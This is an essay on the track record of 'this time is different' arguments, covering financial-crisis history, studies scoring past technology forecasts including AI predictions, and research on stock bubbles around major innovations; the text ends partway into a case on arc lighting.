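# "This time is different": the track record of claims about transformative technologies, and how to judge comparisons with past manias

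## What "this time is different" can mean

In finance, "this time is different" is a stock phrase for a mistake investors make late in a boom, when they find reasons why prices that once looked absurd are now reasonable. People have since used the phrase in arguments about technology. When someone says that a new invention will change the economy more than anything before it, someone else replies that enthusiasts have said so about every invention and have always been wrong. That reply relies on a track record, so its strength depends on which past claims the record covers and whether the claim in dispute is of the same kind.

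Farnam Street's *This Time is Different*, a short essay on a decision-making website, gives a typical version of the warning that people who dwell on what is unique about a situation neglect the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. Its examples are internet shares in the 1990s, the early car makers and an imaginary colleague who has botched the office tax returns three years in a row. These examples involve very different kinds of error, and a poor record on one need not carry over to another.

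### Where the warning comes from

Most writers credit the phrase to John Templeton (1912–2008), an American-born British fund manager. The investor Marks (2019) writes in *This Time It's Different* that he first saw it in a *New York Times* article of October 11, 1987, in which Anise Wallace reported Templeton's view that these were the four most dangerous words in investing. Eight days later the US stock market fell 22 percent in a day. Templeton may not have been the first to use the words as a warning. In *The four most expensive words in the English language*, Popik found a Miami newspaper of February 1987 quoting a market observer named Kern, who went further and said it is never different.

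Templeton was more careful than that. *16 Rules for Investment Success* (Templeton, 1993) warns of the cost to investors who say that this time is different "when in fact it's virtually a repeat of an earlier situation". An investor who says so when the situation really is new has made no mistake. In Wallace's 1987 article, Templeton conceded that people who say things are different are right 20 percent of the time. The hard part is knowing which times those are, as *Will It Be Different This Time?* (Marks, 1996) remarks. The 20 percent looks like an impression from long experience, since the article, as Marks quotes it, lists no cases behind the figure.

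Two economists, Rogoff and Reinhart (2009), gave the phrase its academic weight with *This Time is Different*, which assembled data on financial crises in 66 countries over eight centuries. Their subject is borrowing, including government defaults, bank failures and currency crashes. In a talk that year, recorded in Carnegie Council's *This Time Is Different* (2009), Rogoff recalled assurances they had heard while working at the International Monetary Fund that Argentina was safe because it had tied its currency to the dollar, Brazil because it had let its currency float, and Turkey because it was in Europe. An earlier working paper by Reinhart and Rogoff, also titled *This Time is Different*, argues that the error recurs because major defaults come years or decades apart, which makes it easy for policymakers and investors to think the problem belongs to the past.

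The mathematician Odlyzko pointed out in *Book Review* that Reinhart and Rogoff set technological innovation aside, mention the internet bubble only at the end of their preamble and refer only briefly to Britain's three great railway manias. They did so because they think damage to the banking system does the lasting harm, and the recession after the internet crash was mild. The best-known evidence behind the warning is therefore about debt. It helps in judging whether a company that borrows heavily to build data centres can repay its lenders, but is of little help in judging whether the software in those data centres will do what its makers expect.

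### Four claims about a technology

Someone who says "this time is different" about an invention may mean that it will work and spread. This claim about adoption is wrong if the invention doesn't do in ordinary use what its promoters described, or if it does but few people want it. The promoters also have to set a deadline, because otherwise nothing could count against the claim.

A claim about timing is stricter. A prediction that the change will come soon is wrong if the change doesn't happen in time, even if it happens later. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch describe eToys, an online toy shop whose chief executive expected in early 2000 that traditional shops would soon disappear. Buying toys online did become ordinary, but eToys had closed by March 2001.

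An investor who is right about an invention but expects its profits too early will overpay. At a required return of 8 percent a year, a profit of $100 is worth about $68 today if it arrives in five years, and about $21 if it arrives in twenty. The fifteen-year delay removes more than two-thirds of the value.

Another claim is about price, that companies built on the technology are worth what their shares cost. It is wrong if the companies go on to earn less than the price required. Near the top of the internet boom, Warren Buffett argued for keeping this claim separate from the others in *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999). He said that the car industry had transformed the United States and produced at least 2,000 makes of car, yet by the 1990s only three US car companies remained, none of them a great investment. He added that the country's airlines, taken together,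 had made no money from the beginning of aviation to 1992. He concluded that an investor should ask how durable a company's advantage over its competitors is, and that the industry's effect on society is a poor guide to this.

Early telephone shares show how far a price can move while the invention stays the same. In mid-1879, three years after Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone, his backers sold shares with a face value of $100 for $50. Goldfarb and Kirsch cannot tell whether buyers doubted that the network would work, that people would pay for it, or that Bell's company could survive competition from the telegraph giant Western Union. Western Union then settled with Bell's company and agreed to stay out of telephones, and within months the last of the shares sold for $600.

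The most ambitious claim is that the technology will affect growth, work or safety more than earlier technologies did. The usual comparison is with a general-purpose technology such as electricity, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The claim is wrong if the relevant measure (such as output per hour, the share of adults in work, or deaths from accidents and attacks) stays within the range that followed those earlier technologies. Anyone making the claim therefore has to name the measure and say whether the effect is due now or later. Bank of America's analysts, for example, called AI bigger than electricity and the internet combined in the same report that estimated its current lift to productivity at 0.1 percent a year. Both statements could be true, but only the one about the present can be checked today.

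People often confuse these claims. *‘Nobody knows anything’ and ‘this time is different’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets Templeton's warning beside the view of Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that the questions that matter about AI are how good it will get and how fast. Templeton was talking about investors' reasons for paying high prices and Mollick about what AI will be able to do and how soon, so both can be right, although Lichtenberg concludes that they can't. AI could outdo every earlier technology while most shareholders in AI companies lose money, or it could disappoint while someone who bought cheaply does well.

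### How the claims come apart

Evidence about whether a technology transformed the economy doesn't settle whether its early investors lost money, or vice versa. Each of the four combinations of answers has at least one example.

| | Early investors lost money | Early investors made money |
|---|---|---|
| **The technology transformed the economy** | Radio in the 1920s | British railways of the 1830s |
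| **It did not** | Subprime mortgage lending in the 2000s | The safety razor |

Radio illustrates the case sceptics usually have in mind. Shares in RCA, the leading American radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to a peak of $568 in September 1929. By 1932 they had fallen to $15, so even someone who had bought in January 1926 and held on had a large loss.

The railway investors of the 1830s did well after a few bad years. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that they kept funding construction through depressions and financial panics, while the market often valued their shares below what they had put in. By July 1847 the established lines were paying dividends of 7.3 percent on the money invested, when government bonds had recently yielded about 3 percent.

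The bottom row is harder to fill, because historians mostly write about inventions that mattered. Subprime lending (mortgages for borrowers with weak credit) was a financial product, and an invention only in a loose sense. Opalesque's *There is no doubt that investors are applying exuberance* (2025) summarises a memo in which Howard Marks gives it as an example of a fad that, unlike railways and the internet, left no lasting progress. The safety razor made money for Gillette's early shareholders but changed little besides shaving.

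How a case is classified also depends on which investors count as early. An RCA shareholder who sold in September 1929 did very well. People who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost heavily, although investors in the 1830s had profited from the same technology.

The railways also show why a fall in prices is weak evidence that investors were foolish. A boom and bust is any large rise and fall in prices, whether or not the rise was reasonable at the time. A bubble is a boom and bust in which prices rise well above what the assets' future earnings justify. British railway shares went through a boom and bust in the 1830s, but by Odlyzko's account the earnings eventually justified the investment, so this was not a bubble. Identifying a bubble while prices are still rising requires a forecast of those earnings, which is the point in dispute. Goldfarb and Kirsch avoid this forecast by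 calling a boom and bust a bubble if many novice investors came in and a recognisable story about the technology's future accompanied the buying.

### Why a record needs both kinds of error

Arguing from the past requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take the base rate. In Templeton's remark, the reference class is the occasions on which investors said that things were different, and the base rate of their being right is 20 percent. A person with no other information might then give the next such claim a prior of 20 percent, the prior being the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence particular to the case. This prior doesn't apply to a claim about what an invention can do, since Templeton's cases were about markets.

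Any such tally also usually counts only false alarms, which are claims that something exceptional was coming when it was not. It leaves out misses, where people failed to expect something exceptional that did come. False alarms are easy to collect because somebody made a confident prediction that proved wrong. Misses leave less evidence. The investors who would pay only half the face value for Bell's shares in 1879 may have made this error, but most of them kept their money and wrote nothing down.

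Some invented numbers show how a record that leaves out the misses can mislead. Suppose that 100 inventions appear and 10 of them transform the economy. Enthusiasts pick out 30 as exceptional, and 6 of those do transform it. The enthusiasts have raised 24 false alarms and are right one time in five, as in Templeton's estimate. A sceptic who dismisses all 100 raises no false alarms and is right 90 times. A list of false alarms alone would give the sceptic a perfect score, even though the sceptic missed all 10 transformative inventions and the enthusiasts missed 4.

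The full count, unlike the 24 failures alone, also shows that the enthusiasts had some ability to identify transformative inventions. Of the inventions they picked, 20 percent transformed the economy, compared with about 6 percent (4 of 70) of those they passed over. Most of their picks failed, but they were still more than three times as likely to succeed as the rest.

Goldfarb and Kirsch make a similar point about the causes of bubbles. In their example, a breeder finds that most winners of the Triple Crown, the leading American series of horse races, ate more oats and grains than vegetables. The breeder can't tell whether this diet helps horses win without checking what the losers ate. So Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations, whether or not a bubble had formed around them, while earlier writers had mostly started from the famous crashes.

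### "Like every other time" is also a forecast

The sceptical reply is itself a prediction that the outcome will resemble past outcomes, although it sounds like a cautious refusal to predict. People who have made that prediction have a track record too.

Some warnings based on past crises have been very good. In late 2007, while the stock market was still doing well, Reinhart and Rogoff compared the United States with countries that had suffered severe financial crises since the Second World War. They found the same rise in house prices and the same borrowing from abroad, and said that if the pattern held, share and property prices would fall sharply, as they did in 2008. Wallace's article, published eight days before the 1987 crash, looks even better, though the timing must have been partly luck.

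Marks's 1996 memo was a less successful warning of this kind, written when the Dow Jones index of US shares stood at 6,547. By July 1999 the index had reached 11,194, about 71 percent higher. Marks had declined to say when a fall would come, and the firm stayed fully invested, so the memo was not exactly wrong, but it was of little use to anyone deciding when to sell. Asked in 2019 whether a recession was coming, Marks said yes and joked that this answer could never be proved wrong. A forecast needs a date, whether it comes from a sceptic or an enthusiast.

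It also needs a reference class, and there is generally more than one. Templeton's 1993 list ends with a rule against being fearful too often, because optimists had been right about US shares for a hundred years. Templeton thought the Dow had at least an even chance of reaching 6,000 by the start of the new century, and it did so years early. That forecast relied on precedent, as did the warning about the four words, but it drew on the past century, which suggested holding shares, rather than on past booms, which suggested selling them.

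British railway investors learned how much the choice of precedent matters. In the mid-1830s, promoters could point to only a couple of successful lines, and critics objected to extrapolating from so few. Odlyzko considers those objections very reasonable, but the critics turned out to be wrong. When *The Times* denounced a new rush into railway shares in the autumn of 1845, an observer answered that critics had said the same ten years earlier, and that the 27 older companies were, as far as the observer knew, all paying a fair return or about to. This was much better evidence than the promoters of the 1830s had, but the investors who relied on it lost a great deal of money. Odlyzko argues that this was to a substantial extent because the earlier boom had turned out so well.

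## How accurate past forecasts about technology have been

Several researchers have checked old predictions about technology and counted how many came true. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century, and for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts judged which ones had happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a larger study funded by the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, checked forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), from the US Army Research Laboratory, checked predictions made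 in the 1990s about the equipment armies would have by 2020.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions of 1890–1940 | It had come true or was coming true | Under 50% |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations for 2000 | On average, the experts rated it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts from 16 documents, on technology and other subjects | It happened close to the predicted date | 36% (37% for technology) |
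| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere in the world, with part marks for near misses | 76% |

The accuracy scores range from about a third to three-quarters, largely because the studies used different tests, so an average would mean little. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because it applied the same test to every forecast.

### Predictions that nothing would change

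Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions that the status quo would continue and predictions of change. The sceptical reply to "this time is different" amounts to predicting that the status quo will continue. If that reply were a safe default, such predictions should have been clearly more accurate than predictions of change.

The predictions Wise collected probably leaned towards disputed matters, because people seldom write down that something will stay the same unless somebody else has said it won't. So the result doesn't mean that half of everything changes. But people also make the sceptical reply about disputed matters, so the result is still relevant to it.

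A forecast of no change is hard to beat over a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group, asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. The institute has since scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumes no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change, as a sceptic would, is therefore a good default for ordinary questions about the next two or three years, but Wise's result gives no reason to think that it keeps this advantage over decades.

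Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than they predicted the technologies themselves. A forecast that a machine will work therefore deserves more trust than a forecast of what it will do to employment or growth, even when the same person makes both. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

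### Why forecasts about computing did better

Kahn and Wiener's list included both excellent and terrible forecasts. Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the four that Albright's experts rated highest. The four they rated lowest included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

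When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication had come true. None of the other fields, which included transport, health, defence and materials, did better than about 50 percent. Albright attributes the difference to trends that anyone could see in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, and each fall in cost let more people experiment and learn, which led to further improvement.

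Kott and Perconti found a similar gap thirty years later. The 38 forecasts about collecting, processing and disrupting information scored 87 percent on average, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 65 percent. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 95 percent, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored only 50 percent.

The pattern is probably real, then, but other fields also had long trends, which weakens Albright's explanation. Airliners had been getting faster for forty years by 1967, yet today's fly at about the same speed as the jets of that time. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that Kahn's institute expected too much because it projected the past pace of progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life. The same method would have underestimated only electronics. Forecasters who follow steady trends therefore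 also need to judge which ones will last.

Computing may also score high partly because it advanced quickly. A forecast still counts as right under both Albright's test and Kott and Perconti's if the innovation arrives ten years early, so a field that develops faster than forecasters expected will still score well.

Some further evidence favors measured trends over opinion. In Mullins's count, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 49 percent of the time, and forecasts based on expert opinion 17 percent. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one study, which the research institute RAND published in 1964, and 36 of the 38 successful trend forecasts came from two documents, one by NASA on space and one by the United Nations on urban and rural population. The gap may therefore reflect the subjects more than the methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament avoids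 this problem because it tested people and forecasting rules on the same questions. Extending the current trend again beat the individual forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still gave no sign of beating the trend.

### How the scoring rules change the result

Mullins counted a forecast as right only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003, and a thirty-year forecast had nine years' leeway on each side. By this test, 152 of the 423 forecasts succeeded, or 36 percent. However, 236, or 56 percent, had come true at some date, including some events that had already happened when the forecast came out. The 36 percent figure is relevant to claims about timing, while the 56 percent figure is closer to a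 test of whether predicted events happen at all.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that the rule also produced some strange results. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, and Mullins marked it wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. Another was that 55.2 percent of working-age Canadian women would be in work in 1990. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5 percent, but the forecast counted as wrong because the share had reached 55 percent in 1985, just outside the permitted margin. Mullins calculated that random guesses would have been right 21 percent of the time. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the study, found this comparison unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

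Kott and Perconti's figure of 76 percent comes from a more lenient test. A technology passed if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into trial use, even if no army had adopted it. They discarded statements that were too vague to score, and scored the rest two years before the forecasts fell due. Some forecasts on their list also contradict each other. For example, one source expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on air or ground vehicles.

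Many old forecasts are too vague to score under any rule. RAND's 1964 study included a prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It's unclear whether a computer that plays chess better than any human would qualify, so two judges could agree about what computers could do in 2000 and still score the prediction differently. The study also included a prediction that weather forecasts would become reliable between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable".

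The choice of forecasts can matter even more. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* uses a count by Arb, a small research firm, of predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov got 23 right and 29 wrong, or 44 percent right, and another 14 were ambiguous. On difficult technology predictions with a definite date, he scored 83 percent, but that is five right and one wrong, with four ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous predictions as failures lowers the 44 percent to 35 and the 83 percent to 50.

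Estimates of the accuracy of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever faster progress in computing, vary even more. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis put it at 86 percent. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the list of predictions Diamandis had cited and put it at 7 percent. Karnofsky mentions two other projects that assessed predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were rated true about as often as false, and those for 2019 were rated false almost three times as often as true.

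Karnofsky concluded that the record of people who think about the distant future "seems fine". Asimov and Clarke got nearly half their predictions right, even though they were looking at least thirty years ahead and often predicting things that weren't obvious. Heinlein did much worse. He got 32 percent right overall, and only one of the 17 difficult predictions that Arb could score. Karnofsky thought all three were mediocre but far from hopeless, given how little work they had put into forecasting.

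Luu reached a harsher view after grading predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, none of whom had a good record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu blames a habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. In the United States, it was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually at the time.

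People with detailed knowledge of their field did better in Luu's scoring. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, scored 50 percent. Wise, by contrast, found that expertise hardly helped, and Luu's evidence is weak, since Luu picked the better forecasters from memory and admits that this may bias the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan got a perfect score, but mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, and a percentage is a poor measure of skill unless we know how hard the predictions were.

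Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than it seems. Karnofsky asked whether people can say anything useful about the distant future, and set aside how confident forecasters had been. Luu looked for methods that deserve trust today. A person who gets 45 percent of bold predictions right knows something about the future but can still be badly overconfident, as Kahn and Wiener seem to have been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes as the share they expected to come true.

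### False alarms about AI

Forecasts about computing have the best record, but the early forecasts about AI, which came from the field's founders, are a clear exception. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

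The chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Mullins's rule would have allowed an error of three years. These promises also rested on less evidence than the computing forecasts that Albright examined. Engineers could measure the falling cost of a calculation, but nobody could measure progress towards a machine that could do any work a person can do.

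Sponsors of AI research lost patience long before 1997. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding for it ended. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led to deep cuts in Britain, and the American defence research agency reduced its spending on AI at about the same time. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Many of these proved expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and funding shrank again. People in the field call these slumps AI winters.

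An AI winter is good evidence that the promises before it had the timing wrong, but much weaker evidence about what the technology would eventually do. Machine translation, for example, is now an everyday tool. For much of the period that included these slumps, most AI researchers also thought that neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections) had little future, but today's leading AI systems are all neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton was one of the few who kept working on them.

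Hinton later raised a false alarm as well. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software can now match specialists on some kinds of scan, but in 2025 American hospitals were short of radiologists, and training programmes were offering a record number of places.

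Hinton said that year that his remark had been about reading images, and that it was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. This defends his prediction about the software better than it defends his advice. The advice assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, which is a prediction about the technology's effects, and Wise found effects harder to predict than the technology itself. A country that had followed the advice in 2016 would have made its shortage of radiologists worse.

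These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often forecasts about AI fail. They do show that leading researchers can be wrong by decades about their own field.

### Misses about AI

The best evidence of inaccurate forecasts comes from the 2022 tournament. Four of the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

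| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single outcome that a forecaster thought 2 percent likely proves little, because such outcomes should happen 2 percent of the time. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, and the specialists' about 1 in 500. But all four questions depended on progress in language models, so it is fairer to say the forecasters made one large mistake than four.

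The superforecasters and specialists were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 32 times the actual amount, and the specialists' was 60 times. Both groups overestimated progress in industrial equipment and underestimated it in software, which is roughly the pattern Kay described for the forecasts of the 1960s.

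A later survey contains another possible miss, in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

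The experts had thought such a result more likely than not, so they were not wrong about whether it would happen, but their forecast implied that it was unlikely to happen early. A 60 percent chance over fifteen years, at a constant yearly rate, works out at about 6 percent in the first year. Anyone who expected AI to improve over that period should have put the first-year chance even lower.

Caution about AI has therefore led to recent errors too. But these errors don't show that the boldest forecasters are right, because most of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence, and the truth could lie anywhere between the two. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term risks to humanity, so the early results don't show whose long-term views to trust.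 Those results also concern what AI can do on tests, whereas many of the disputed claims are about its effects on the economy.

### The count that nobody has made

No study measures how often technologies called unprecedented at the time turned out to be so. The sceptical reply depends on that rate, and the scores above are a poor substitute for it. Kahn and Wiener's list includes satellite broadcasts to homes, and Kott and Perconti's includes laser-guided tank shells and robot scouts. These are forecasts that a particular device will exist. Very few forecasts on either list imply that something will change the economy more than anything before it, so using 37 or 45 percent as the prior for such a claim would take the base rate from the wrong reference class.

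To measure how accurate forecasts have been, a researcher would have to start from what people said at the time, because a list compiled afterwards would favour inventions that are still remembered. Each claim would need a date and a way to measure whether it came true. The researcher would also have to follow technologies that nobody thought exceptional, to count the transformative ones that forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti regard the lack of such a count as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and a common one in research on technology forecasts.

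Even a complete count would leave a wide margin of error. If ten technologies had attracted the claim and two had justified it, the rate would be 20 percent, but one more success would raise it to 30 percent and one fewer would lower it to 10. The rate would then depend heavily on how the researcher classified a single doubtful case, such as the internet.

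## How often major inventions set off a stock market bubble

Researchers have counted how often successful inventions came with a bubble, though nobody has counted how often technologies called unprecedented really were. If most of the inventions that transformed the economy had bubbles, then a bubble is weak evidence that the technology behind it is overrated, though people often cite it as such.

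Three studies supply most of the evidence. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) used a statistical test to look for bubbles around important innovations. Goldfarb and Kirsch compared innovations that had bubbles with those that didn't, to find out what causes bubbles. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) started from share prices instead of innovations and followed industries whose shares had risen steeply.

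| Study | Cases | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Sorescu and colleagues | 51 major innovations of 1825–2000 | A rapid rise and later fall in the share price of the company behind the innovation |
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | 58 major innovations of 1850–1970, then 30 more recent ones | A boom and bust with many novice investors and a recognisable story about the future |
| Greenwood and colleagues | 40 steep rises in the shares of a US industry, 1928–2012 | A fall of at least 40 percent within the next two years |

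### Bubbles around 51 innovations

Sorescu and colleagues found bubbles in about 37 of their 51 cases, or 73 percent. In INFORMS's summary, *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), Alina Sorescu complained that earlier researchers had mostly looked back at price swings without a formal test and had made little attempt to link them to particular innovations.

A formal test leaves less to the researcher's judgement, but it can't show whether investors were unreasonable. This test detects a rapid rise in share prices followed by a fall, which is closer to a boom and bust than to a bubble in the strict sense. It also needs share price data, so the 73 percent figure doesn't apply to inventions whose makers had no publicly traded shares.

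In this sample, the bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, meaning more different from existing products, and for those that were better known to the public when they went on sale. They were also larger for innovations that could become more valuable as other firms built products around them, as smartphones did when people wrote apps for them.

The companies also raised more new money from shareholders in larger bubbles, so investors' enthusiasm helped fund investment. Their shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, which Sorescu and colleagues take as a sign that the innovations created value in spite of the bubble. But few investors can have bought at the start and held throughout, and those who bought near the top did much worse. The result also covers only the companies that introduced the innovations, not the imitators that went bankrupt.

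### How the definition changes the count

Whether telephone shares went through a bubble in the 1880s depends on how a bubble is defined. Goldfarb and Kirsch reconstructed the prices from Boston newspapers. A share rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, perhaps because lawsuits still threatened Alexander Graham Bell's patents. After the US Supreme Court upheld Bell's rights in 1887, the price recovered and stayed at about $200 to $230 until late 1889.

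The price doubled in 17 months and then quickly fell by 49 percent, a drop large enough to count as a crash in Greenwood and colleagues' study. Yet someone who bought in October 1881 and held for eight years gained at least 38 percent, before dividends.

It is harder to tell whether novices drove the price up. Before 1881 the public could hardly buy telephone shares. At one of the early Bell companies, 12 people owned more than half the stock. The other shareholders held an average of more than 11 shares each, with a total face value three times what an American worker earned in a year. Access later became easier, but Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether the episode was a bubble.

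Their definition requires novice investors and a story as well as a boom and bust, so applying it can never yield more bubbles than simply counting booms and busts among the same inventions. This is one reason not to treat 73 percent as the rate for bubbles in the strict sense. Another is that their sample includes technologies the public had no direct way to invest in.

### Why some inventions had no bubble

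Goldfarb and Kirsch chose the innovations they studied from research on long waves, the theory that major inventions drive cycles of growth lasting several decades. They found that some of these inventions had speculative bubbles and others did not. For instance, they found no speculation around insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health. The laser and polyester had no boom and bust either.

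They used the history of each invention and the newspapers of the time to identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about who will profit. When electric lighting appeared, nobody knew whether the profits would come from making bulbs or selling current, and there were no meters to measure how much current customers used. In the early days of radio, investors could bet on broadcasting, receivers or transmitting equipment. Such uncertainty leads investors with different theories to buy different companies, which raises prices across the industry. A strong patent has the opposite effect. After the courts upheld Bell's patent, investors who wanted to bet on the telephone had mostly one company to choose.

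Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2021), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, developed a theory of how this happens and tested it on more than a million American patents. In a bubble, a new invention raised its maker's share price by more than the company's later results justified. Competitors' shares did not fall to match, even though the invention hurt their profits. According to the Carlson School, Loualiche's business school, the data cover 49 industries between 1962 and 2017, and the researchers followed the companies' sales and profits for up to five years.

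This can produce a bubble even if everyone is right about the technology and the size of its market. Suppose five companies are competing for a market that will be worth $10 billion to a single winner, and each has the same chance. Each company is then worth $2 billion. But if the only people who buy a company's shares are those who give it a 50 percent chance, they will pay up to $5 billion for it, and the five together could cost $25 billion, two and a half times what they are worth. Doubters could bring the prices down by betting against the shares, but that is risky and sometimes impossible.

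Goldfarb and Kirsch's second condition for a bubble is that the public can trade shares in companies whose fortunes depend on the one technology. Tesla gave investors a direct bet on electric cars, whereas a share in General Motors was mostly a bet on petrol cars. If a large, varied company develops an invention in one division, even great enthusiasm for it may hardly move the share price.

The third condition is a story that leads many people to expect the same future. A public event often helps to spread it. After Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft businesses sold shares to the public. An event can also end a story, as the *Hindenburg* disaster did for airships. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no such event for the laser or polyester, and no plausible story about how new companies would get rich from them. Flight made a better story than Bakelite, the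 first synthetic plastic, although plastics became at least as common as aeroplanes.

Novice investors are the fourth condition. Goldfarb and Kirsch tracked the number of novices partly through the cost of investing, such as how many months of wages an average worker needed to buy an average share on the New York Stock Exchange. They argue that novices prefer inventions they have seen or used. A 1922 radio broadcast of the Metropolitan Opera gave ordinary people an idea of what radio was for, whereas the Nipkow disk of 1885, a component critical to the later development of television, meant nothing to them.

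This theory is partly circular, because its definition of a bubble already includes novices and a story. Goldfarb and Kirsch reduce the problem by also comparing price movements directly, with a measure they call frothiness. Prices boomed and crashed in radio and, to a lesser degree, in television and the telephone, but showed no sign of speculation in insulin.

Hindsight is also a problem, because a historian who knows that a boom took place will look harder for the story behind it. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore settled their theory before applying it to 30 more recent technologies, including liquid crystal displays, keyhole surgery and the internet. This is a fairer test, although they already knew how the internet boom had ended. They also discuss technologies that had no bubble even though their theory predicted one, and say that the four conditions only change the odds of a bubble.

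The theory also doesn't predict timing. In *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, a Maryland Today interview from 2019, when the book came out, Goldfarb said a bubble was certainly forming in machine learning and Tesla was probably overvalued. Tesla's shares had risen more than tenfold by the end of 2021. Goldfarb may have been right that they were too expensive, but anyone who bet against them in 2019 would have faced enormous losses by then.

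### Arc lighting in Cleveland and London

One of Goldfarb and Kirsch's cases comes close to an experiment, because the same invention went on sale in two places with very different stock markets. On April 29, 1879, the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, which make light by passing a current between two carbon rods. Newspapers reported that the lamps turned night into day. Two of the four conditions were now in place, since people had a story that electric light was bound to triumph, and nobody yet knew how best to make money from it.

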